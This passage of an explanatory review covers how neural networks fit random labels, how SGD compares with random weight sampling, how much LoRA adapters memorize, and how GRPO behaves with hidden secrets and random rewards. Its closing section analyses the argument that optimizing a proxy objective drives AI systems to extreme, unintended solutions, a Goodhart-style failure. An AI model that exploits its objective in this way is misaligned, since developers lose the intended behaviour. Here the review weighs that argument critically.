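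| Task | Slope, fixed settings | Slope, scaled settings |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

Most weights in these networks connect two layers that both grow with the width, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. If each weight could store a fixed amount, the slope would be about 0.5. The slopes for random labels are close to 0.5, which agrees with the earlier finding by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues that the number of random labels a network can fit grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. However, noise images were harder to fit than random labels for Attri and Guth's networks, but easier for Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' networks.

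For networks four times the base width, Attri and Guth recorded the epoch t₉₅ at which training accuracy first reached 95%. With the fixed settings, the results for n images followed the formula

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

The value of a was about 10.3 epochs for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three.

When b is 75,000 and the network trains on all 50,000 images, b/n is 1.5 epochs, and the formula gives about 12 epochs for true labels, 36 for random labels and 31 for random pixels. Random labels therefore take about three times as long as true ones, which is consistent with the small constant factor that Zhang and colleagues reported. With 3,125 images, b/n is 24 epochs, and the formula gives about 34 epochs for true labels and 59 for random labels, a ratio of 1.7. Networks also reached 95% sooner on noise images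 than on randomly labelled photographs, although they had to be wider to fit the noise images completely. A large network can therefore fit a task quickly even if that task uses more of a small network's capacity.

The formula implies that a network needs to see each image fewer times when there are more images, even if the labels are random. Attri and Guth call this counter-intuitive, since knowing one random label doesn't help predict another. They conclude that networks don't memorize these labels independently, but don't identify the mechanism.

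One possible explanation for the decline is that every run needs a fixed number of steps before it makes real progress. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b. The constant b is about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 steps with batches of 108. With a larger data set, those steps take fewer epochs, so the observed decline would occur even if memorizing one label didn't make another easier to learn.

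The decline may not be general, since Arpit and colleagues found that the number of epochs needed to fit data containing noise images rose with the size of the data set. Their MLP had about 20 million weights for at most 50,000 digits, so it probably wasn't running out of capacity. The two studies used different networks, images and training settings, and neither shows which difference reversed the trend.

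### Noise images that SGD failed to fit

In Attri and Guth's study, the clearest failures occurred in the scaled settings. On random pixels, networks four times the base width did not completely fit 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images within 100 epochs. Some of these runs were irregular, and Attri and Guth saw training become unstable on this task.

A lack of capacity is unlikely to be why the scaled runs failed. The network had millions of weights, and the 20 networks of the same design in the disagreement experiment came close to a perfect fit on all 50,000 noise images with batches of 128. For each width and data set, the fixed and scaled runs began from the same starting weights but differed in batch size and learning rate. On the full data set, 100 epochs with the scaled settings take only about 2,900 steps, each with a learning rate 16 times as high. With the fixed settings, the formula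 predicts 95% accuracy after about 14,000 smaller steps. More epochs or a lower learning rate might have helped the scaled runs fit the noise, but Attri and Guth did not try to separate the two effects.

The study used only one family of convolutional networks and one collection of images, and all the reported experiments took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. Each combination of task, width, data size and settings was run only once, so some of the irregular results could be due to the random starting weights, and the exact sizes at which training failed may change in a repeat. The paper presents its formula as a summary of the measurements, not as a law. Still, a claim that SGD can fit any labels has to specify the batch size, learning rate and number of steps, because a network with ample capacity can fail to fit the labels under one choice of these settings and nearly fit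 them under another.

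## Comparisons with other ways of searching for the weights

SGD may fit random labels because it is a strong search method, or because wide networks are so easy to fit that almost any sensible search would succeed. Running SGD alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have compared it with other methods, the crudest of which draws whole networks at random until one fits the training data.

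### Drawing networks at random

Suppose we draw all of a network's weights at random from any fixed distribution and check whether the network gives n training images the labels we want. The chance of success, averaged over all possible ten-class labellings, is 10⁻ⁿ, the same as for guessing the labels directly. A network's design can make some labellings far more likely than others, but only by making the rest less likely.

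Randomly drawn weights are very unlikely to fit random labels. For at most one labelling in a million can a draw's chance of success be a million times the average. For almost all labellings of 50,000 images, that chance is therefore below 10⁻⁴⁹⁹⁹⁴, whereas SGD fits such labels in a single training run. Even with only 20 images, a computer that tested a billion networks per second would typically need about 3,000 years to find one that fits.

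*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing random weights that make nearly the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The method tends to underestimate this chance, and it counts only the region around one trained network, so the chance of drawing some equally good network could be much higher.

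### Searches that keep partial progress

A method can beat these odds without being powerful. A combination lock with n dials of ten digits may take 10ⁿ tries if the only feedback is whether it opens. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 10n tries are enough, or 500,000 for 50,000 dials. Random drawing is like trying to open the first lock, because it throws away a network that gets one label wrong along with one that gets them all wrong. The training loss contains a separate penalty for every image, so a search that follows it can keep the labels it already has right while it corrects others. The comparison isn't exact, because correcting the network's answer for one image can make its answer for another wrong.

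Solving linear equations is also far faster than random drawing at finding weights that fit random labels. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, cite a theorem about convolutional layers with more outputs than there are training images. If the weights of such a layer are random, its outputs are almost certain to be linearly independent across the images, so a weighted sum of them can match any labels. One small filter applied to an MNIST digit gives 576 outputs. Finding a ten-class labelling of 576 digits by random drawing takes about 10⁵⁷⁶ tries on average, while solving the equations for the weights in the sum takes about 64 million multiplications.

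Extra width doesn't help random drawing, since the chance that a draw fits n random labels averages 10⁻ⁿ for a network of any size. But width does change how far the weights must move in a search. In a linear model with random features and 33 weights per label, moving the weights by about a quarter of their starting length, or less, is enough for an exact fit, provided the labels are no larger than the starting outputs. With more weights per label, the distance shrinks further. Fits can therefore make up a vanishing share of all weight settings and still lie close to almost every starting point, where a modest local search will find them.

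### Guess-and-check

The best-known experiments that draw weights at random study generalization rather than the ability to fit. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) investigated whether networks perform well on new images because SGD steers towards good solutions or because good solutions are more common. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings with low training loss, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that don't.

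The main test used guess-and-check, which drew every weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeated this until the network labelled all the training images correctly. Each training set had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network had more than 10,000 weights, and some settings of them fitted the training set while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check could have returned one of those settings, but the networks it found had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD.

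For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced guess-and-check with searches that keep partial progress but compute no gradients. The slides for their conference talk, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), describe two. Pattern search picks a weight at random and moves it by a fixed step, shortening the step when no single move helps. Random greedy search adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. These searches take small steps from a starting point, as SGD does, so their results are weak evidence about which solutions are most common. The researchers acknowledge in another set of slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that the larger experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

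The similarity between guess-and-check and SGD also depends on the method of comparison. Once a network labels every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number lowers the loss without changing any answer. The researchers therefore rescaled each layer before computing the loss, and compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. According to the slides, SGD would perform "much much better" without this grouping, because most networks found by guess-and-check had higher losses. So SGD was finding unusually good fits, and the grouping removed that advantage from the comparison.

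### SGD with better starting weights

Peleg and Hein traced part of the result to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 more by guess-and-check. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed, because in this kind of network the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which class gets the highest score.

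Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and gradients are tiny as soon as the network classifies all 16 images correctly, and SGD almost stops moving. The original comparison was between random networks and an SGD run that stalled at the first weights it found that fit the images.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. As SGD continued to lower the loss, it moved the class boundaries further from the images.

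SGD's test accuracy improved with width, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same, as did the number of draws it needed to find a fit. The LeNets for MNIST ranged from 269 weights at the narrowest to 43,746 at the widest. Adding depth made guess-and-check worse and did not help SGD, at least on these tiny training sets.

### Why the comparisons use true labels

With random labels, no network can do better than chance on new images, so comparing test accuracy would be pointless. True labels also keep guess-and-check feasible for more images. With two classes, the probability of matching n labels, averaged over all possible labelings, is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images in their main experiments because the computation needed for sampling grows exponentially.

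An appendix to their paper nevertheless includes guess-and-check results for 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. At the average probability across all labellings, one fit would take about 3 × 10³⁸ draws, too many to run. Random networks must therefore produce the true labels of these digits far more often than a typical labelling. The two digits look different enough for many simple functions to separate them, and random networks tend to express simple functions. Random labels don't follow a simple pattern, so guess-and-check's success on true labels doesn't show that it could replace SGD in the random-label experiments, even for 128 images.

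### Whether random fits generalize with more data

A later proof shows that guess-and-check can fail on problems where gradient descent is known to do well. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. As the width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better at predicting the remaining measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data.

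A product of two random matrices helps show why. Each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms, one for each unit of width. When the width is large, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so measuring some combinations of them gives no information about the others. Alexander and colleagues also proved that greater depth has the opposite effect in linear networks, where guess-and-check eventually generalizes perfectly. By contrast, depth hurt generalization in Peleg and Hein's LeNet experiments, though they did not present this as a general rule.

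More data can help random fits. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a bound for a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fit of width W and depth D gives wrong predictions on new inputs with a probability of at most about

wdWD/n

ignoring logarithms and constant factors. Take a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10. The large network has around nine million weights, but the bound becomes informative after a few hundred thousand examples. The reason is that a small network can be built into a large one in an enormous number of ways, so fits based on the small network outnumber the rest.

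Corrupting m of the labels raises the bound to about W(wD + m)d/n. When every label is random, m equals n and the bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang also note that this kind of random selection is infeasible. Their theorem describes the solutions that exist but offers no practical alternative to SGD.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the effect of data size using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, rather than drawing settings at random until some fit the training data. To do this, they used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and favoured accuracy combinations estimated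 to be rare, updating the estimates as it went, until it visited all combinations about equally often. They derived the estimated counts from the corrections needed to even out the visits.

The advantage of gradient training over a typical random fit generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage with a few training images, while another group, using much more data, estimated that typical fits often generalized as well as those found by SGD. But 600 images are only 1% of MNIST, and networks whose weights can take only two values may behave differently from ordinary ones.

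### SGD compared with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues compared the individual solutions that the two methods produce, as well as their average accuracy. In their main experiment, they used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images with true labels. They did this a million times, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. After each run, they recorded the labels the network gave to 100 test images. They then counted how often each list of labels came up, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists.

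The researchers could not feasibly draw random weights until a network fitted 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes mathematically how the outputs of infinitely wide random networks vary together. This let them sample the predictions of random networks that fit the training data, without drawing any weights.

SGD and random sampling agreed closely. They had 913 lists in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the results from each method, and the estimated probabilities of those lists typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for several variants of SGD, other network designs and other data sets. On this evidence, SGD finds roughly the same networks as random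 sampling, but far faster.

Some of the overlap arises because the task is easy. At these error rates, a typical network makes about two mistakes on 100 test images, and only 5,051 of the possible lists contain two mistakes or fewer. If both methods tend to misclassify the same few badly written digits, they will often produce the same list. This can't fully explain why the probabilities of individual lists are so similar, but it makes the agreement less surprising than it seems from the figure of 10³⁰.

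Peleg and Hein object that the random-sampling estimate assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample networks in proportion to how often random drawing would produce them. They show in a simple model that SGD departs from those proportions within a single low-loss region, though they find it more reasonable that the proportions hold between regions. Another reason for caution is that the tangent-kernel description of training, also an infinite-width approximation, fits SGD only loosely. When Mingard and colleagues sampled from it, the lists they obtained covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

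The test set had to be small because the probability of an exact match falls with every added image. Doubling the set would roughly square the number of runs needed. Random labels would have made the comparison impossible, since networks that memorize them disagree widely about new images. A million runs would probably never produce the same list of predicted labels for 100 new images twice. The close agreement on even and odd digits therefore doesn't show how SGD chooses among networks that have memorized random labels.

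### Perfect fits that generalize badly

SGD can reach a much worse solution from some starting weights than from others, even when the labels are true. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained networks on random labels and then continued training them on the true labels of the same images. To get an especially bad starting point, they copied each image several times, blanked out some pixels in each copy, and gave every copy its own random label.

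They tested four network designs on CIFAR-10 and other image collections. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy on the true labels was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Training on true labels | Random starting weights | Weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
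| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Plain SGD fitted the true labels about as quickly from either starting point, but its final accuracy on new images was almost 29 percentage points lower from the bad one. On CIFAR-100, the drop was as large as 40 points. Maennel and colleagues had found that training on random labels often speeds up later training. The two results are compatible because a network can learn its training labels quickly and still generalize badly.

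Weight decay and augmentation change what training optimizes, so either can make a bad fit score worse than a good one. Momentum changes only the steps, not the objective, yet by itself it removed almost the whole gap. At its usual setting, momentum can make steps in a consistent direction up to ten times as large, which may be enough to move the network away from its bad starting point. Liu and colleagues caution that unusual learning rates might also let plain SGD escape.

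The distances here are fractions of the length of each network's final weights. From the bad start, plain SGD moved only 0.21 before it fitted the true labels, compared with 0.95 from random weights. It had changed the network just enough to correct the labels. With all three additions to SGD, the distance from the bad start was 12.4, but this figure exaggerates the movement because weight decay shrinks the final weights, and dividing by a smaller length gives a larger result.

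The bad solution was 0.88 from the random starting weights and the good one was 0.95, so distance alone can't explain why SGD normally finds the good one. Both fit every training image, and plain SGD reached both with the same network and the same true labels. Many networks have zero training error, and the starting weights, architecture and training settings determine which of them SGD reaches.

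## Experiments in which the objective is not a fixed list of labels

Random labels look like a severe test of an optimizer, but as an objective they suit gradient descent unusually well:

- The training data contain the right answer for every example.
- Each answer stays the same throughout training.
- The lowest possible loss is known in advance to be zero.
- Every example that the network hasn't yet fitted contributes to the gradient.

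Many objectives lack one or more of these features. Removing them from the task shows how much of SGD's success depends on each.

### Labels redrawn every epoch

Suppose an experimenter draws a new random label for every CIFAR-10 image at the start of each epoch. The network can't know the next label, and all ten classes are equally likely. If it gives class c the probability p_c, its expected penalty on the image is

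−(1/10) Σ ln p_c

where the sum runs over the ten classes. The average of several logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of their average, which here is ln 0.1. The expected penalty is therefore at least ln 10, or about 2.30, the same minimum that the population loss has with random labels. If the network gives one class 0.55 and the other nine 0.05 each, the expected penalty is 2.76. If it remains 99% confident in the previous epoch's label and divides the rest equally, the expected penalty is about 6.12.

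Becker and colleagues found chance-level accuracy with redrawn labels, and no optimizer can do better than that on average, whatever the size of the network. A loss that settles near 2.30 is therefore a success on this objective, although the network has fitted nothing.

### Labels that follow a parity rule

A parity task has correct answers and a known minimum loss, but its gradient contains little useful information. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an experiment in which each input was a random string of d zeros and ones. The label depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions was odd or even. The network had 10d hidden units, enough to compute the label for any subset, but its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at about d = 30 it did no better than guessing. The paper proves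 that the gradient of the population loss hardly depends on which subset is used. Across the 2ᵈ possible subsets, the gradient's variance is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For d = 30, the gradient typically differs from its average over all subsets by no more than about G/33,000. The bound applies to any architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't remove the problem.

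If we instead fix a sample of strings and label them by the same rule, a wide enough network can fit them all, because the convergence theorems cover any labels. But it can memorize the labels without learning the rule, and still be guessing on new strings. A computer can easily recover the rule from little more than d examples by solving linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. The network could express this rule, so SGD fell far short of a known optimum. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result doesn't prove that SGD can never learn parity, since a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the rule from gradients on a list of random inputs.

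### How much an adapter can store

Training with rewards also removes the right answer. The training program only scores the answers that the network produces. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, first measured how much such networks can store when they are given every answer, then compared this kind of training with training on rewards in the same network.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to retrain a language model. It leaves the original weights frozen and replaces a weight matrix W with

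W + (a/r)BA

where a is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is a small number. B has r columns and A has r rows, and only these two matrices learn. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 2,000 trainable weights instead of a million.

The researchers trained adapters on random tokens and counted the stored bits as Morris and colleagues had done. Their main base model was a small transformer with 2.2 million weights, which they had trained on Wikipedia text. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while its MLP layers process each position separately. The table shows the results after 256,000 steps.

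| What training could change | Trainable weights | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. An adapter on the MLP layers stored about 50% more than one of nearly the same size on the attention layers, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine capacity. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight.

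These figures are lower bounds. On the small model, the last doubling of training time still raised them by 2 to 7%, and the figures after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% below the final ones.

### Why some readings were low

A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight when the researchers attached it to a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia model under the same settings. The low reading turned out to have a simple cause, so it does not by itself show that an adapter needs the features a model learns from real text.

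But the random model also produced very small output scores. Its highest possible score for a token was about 3.8, while the scores of the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. The model converts scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the favoured token could get at most

e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 0.02

Raising a token's probability from 1 in 2,048 to 0.02 saves only about half of its 11 bits. The adapter could do no better than this, however well it identified the right token. If all the scores were three times as large, the same calculation would give a probability of about 0.98.

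Tan and colleagues then added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores. The adapter on the random model now stored 3.23 bits per weight, more than the 2.96 it stored on the Wikipedia model with the same addition. The earlier low figure had come from a limit on what the network could express, which one extra weight among almost 200,000 removed. Each of these comparisons was a single run, but all five other adapter configurations also stored more on the random model, four of them slightly more and the fifth 31% more.

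The measure can read zero when a data set is too large for the adapter. After 16,000 steps, a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, but by this measure none of the information in 6,400. Each sequence contains 704 bits. Before training, the model needed 1,068 bits on average to encode one, because it had learned from ordinary text and gave random tokens very low probabilities. The adapter had to remove the extra 364 bits before any further saving counted as stored information.

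Training had an effect even in the run that scored zero. It reduced the model's loss on random sequences it had never seen to about 840 bits per sequence, so the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. But it had not brought the loss on any training sequence below 704 bits.

Other runs ended with no bits stored because of their training settings. An adapter on the attention layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B had stored 21% of the bits in 1,200 sequences after 4,000 steps, but none after 8,000. At a third of that learning rate, attention adapters of the same size ended with up to 0.53 bits per weight. Training could therefore lose what it had stored even when the objective was a fixed list of answers, which is the favourable case.

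### Rewards instead of answers

To compare supervised training with rewards, Tan and colleagues trained two versions of a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which lowers −ln p for the tokens of each target answer. The other used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Both made three passes over the same 2,000 questions.

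For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers, eight in this experiment.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it begins with the target and 0 if it doesn't.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

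If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The training data contains the target answer, but the network learns about it only by producing it.

If we treat a whole answer as one choice, with score s and probability p, then raising s lowers the supervised penalty, −ln p, at the rate 1 − p, and increases the expected reward, p, at the rate p(1 − p). When the answer is very unlikely, the supervised rate is close to its maximum and the reward rate is close to zero. If p is 1 in 550, for example, the supervised rate is 0.998 and the reward rate is 0.0018. Both objectives have the same optimum, at p = 1, but only the supervised one has a steep slope far from it.

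### Secrets that the model had to guess

The main task was to read a field, such as an employee's ID number, from a made-up personnel record included in the question. The researchers mixed in other questions whose answers were secrets that appeared only as target answers. One asked for a fictitious user's code, and the target was "49". The network could answer such a question reliably only if it had stored the secret during training.

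There were 18 two-digit secrets of 6.6 bits each and 36 eight-digit secrets of 26.4 bits each. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on ordinary questions about new records, so a normal test of the task would not have shown the difference.

In supervised training, the model stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. In GRPO training, the model never sampled any of the eight-digit secrets, so it had no reward to learn from.

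Two-digit secrets are a closer test, because the model can guess them. For a secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled eight answers per appearance over three passes, or 1,536 in total. Between 0 and 10 of these matched the secret. Before training, encoding such a secret with the model took 9.1 bits on average, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 550. At that rate, 1,536 samples would contain roughly three matches.

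The few matches did have an effect. The model's log loss on a secret fell by 0.10 bits if GRPO had never sampled that secret and by 0.48 bits if GRPO had sampled it ten times. The average loss fell from 9.1 bits to 8.9, which is still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess among two-digit codes, so none of this counts as storage under the measure. Supervised training reduced the loss on the same secrets to 0.03 bits or less.

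GRPO can store answers that the model already tends to give. On a second task, adding three-digit numbers, the model was right 77% of the time before this training, and supervised training and GRPO each raised this to about 94% or more. The researchers measured how much better each adapter predicted its training answers than comparable new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. By this measure, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO could reinforce complete answers because many of its samples were correct and earned rewards.

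The results on the secrets are good evidence against the claim that training comes close to the optimum whatever the objective. The optimum is known, since a network that gives every secret correctly earns the full reward. Supervised training showed that an adapter of the same size can express most of the solution. GRPO also used gradients, but it missed the solution because its gradient depended on answers that the model hardly ever produced.

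The evidence is limited to one model with half a billion weights, one reinforcement-learning method, a reward for exact matches only, and secrets that nobody could work out from the question. GRPO also used a learning rate one-tenth of that used in supervised training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, both of which the researchers describe as standard. They note that longer training or other rewards could lead GRPO to store more. For example, a reward for each correct digit would let a model find an eight-digit secret one digit at a time.

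### Rewards drawn at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer mathematics questions and gave it a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever it answered. The expected reward is therefore one half for every setting of the weights, so an optimizer has no better setting to find. Each reward is also a new draw, so the network can't memorize the rewards as it could memorize a fixed table of random labels.

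GRPO's updates have no consistent direction either. The advantages in each group add up to zero, and every answer is equally likely to receive any of them, so an answer's expected advantage is zero. Individual updates still change the weights, but these changes cancel out on average unless something else biases them.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained heavily on mathematics, initially solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. Training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards that depended on the correct answer. The average random reward can't have improved, because nothing the model did could affect it.

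Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO makes several updates from each set of sampled answers, and clipping discourages these updates from changing a token's probability by more than 20%. Once the probability has risen by more than that, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the average push is downward. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the average push is upward.

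This treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach its limit at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward correction can apply to it. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to choose the tokens it already chose most of the time.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training on random rewards, the model wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also made the original model begin each answer with a sentence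 saying it would use Python, which raised its score by 15 points without any training.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance. With clipping on, rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 worked about as well as those given half the time, while a reward that was always zero changed nothing. Random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had no comparably useful habit to strengthen. Shao and colleagues first conjectured that clipping explained the gains. In a revised version of the paper from February 2026, they present it as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

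### Disagreement about what the random rewards changed

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain on MATH-500 but attributed it mainly to test problems that were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems word for word from a set released after the Qwen model.

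Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewards for accuracy steadily improved the Qwen model's results, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made them worse. Unlike in the MATH-500 setup, the accuracy rewards depended on how close an answer came, because the exact decimals were almost impossible to get right. Shao and colleagues had similarly found that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data had been collected.

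Both accounts use clipping to explain why likely tokens become more likely, but Wu and colleagues think that clipping strengthened memorized answers, not a habit of writing code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the same view as Wu and colleagues and tries to identify the layers of the network where the switch to memorized answers occurs.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better before training if they left out the standard chat format, and that much of its apparent progress only brought it up to this higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement-learning results. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original is given a better prompt, which requires no further training.

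Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both main explanations. They derived a bound on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too weak to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also obtained gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, so the Qwen-Math models having memorized test problems can't fully explain the gains. They also report that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains and sometimes saw performance fall.

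*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The starting model clearly matters, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two versions of a model that changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers and random rewards. The questions matter too. When the researchers replaced them with strings of random tokens, the results depended sharply on whether the strings followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. They suggest that the instruction prompts the model to use skills it already has, and that some of the random updates then strengthen those skills.

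## The inference from fitting noise to extreme solutions

The argument that leads from random labels to dangerous AI systems needs several premises that people often leave unstated:

1. Training drives its objective close to the optimum.
2. The objective differs from what the developers intended.
3. Near the optimum, the objective and the intention come apart.
4. Therefore, training produces extreme solutions that the developers did not intend.

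Fitting random labels supports only the first premise, and only for the training loss on a fixed list of answers. The premise can fail for other objectives. For example, training with rewards did not find secrets that the model almost never guessed.

The experiments can't support the second or third premise, because the experimenters only wanted to know whether the network would fit the labels. They had no further goal that the objective could fail to capture.

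The second premise has plenty of other support. Developers usually train on something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, because they can't directly measure what they want. The third is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of intended and substitute rewards. The paper also derives two training methods that provably avoid the problem, so the outcome in the third premise is common but not inevitable.

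### A loss with a floor and a score with an edge

Even if all three premises hold for some objective, fitting labels is a poor model of how extreme solutions arise. If a two-class classifier scores the correct class m higher than the other, it gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and its penalty is −ln p. When m is 4.6, p is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.01. Doubling m to 9.2 raises p to 0.9999 and lowers the penalty to 0.0001.

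The penalty falls at the rate 1 − p as the lead grows, so the rate shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the same range. Training can keep enlarging the scores forever, but this only makes the network more confident in labels it already gives.

Edge instantiation, the tendency of strong optimization to select extreme solutions that miss the objective's purpose, needs a different kind of objective. The online discussion *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* includes an old story about Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

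Suppose a factory has 1,000 kilograms of steel and makes nails that weigh m grams each, so it can make 1,000,000/m nails. At 5 grams, it can make 200,000 nails, and making each nail slightly lighter adds nails at a rate of 40,000 per gram removed from each. Suppose also that nails under 2 grams bend when hammered, which makes them worthless. At 1 gram, the factory can make a million of these worthless nails, and the rate is a million per gram. At 0.1 grams, the rate is 100 million per gram. The slope gets steeper as the weight of each nail approaches zero, whereas the slope of the classifier's loss gets shallower as the loss approaches its minimum.

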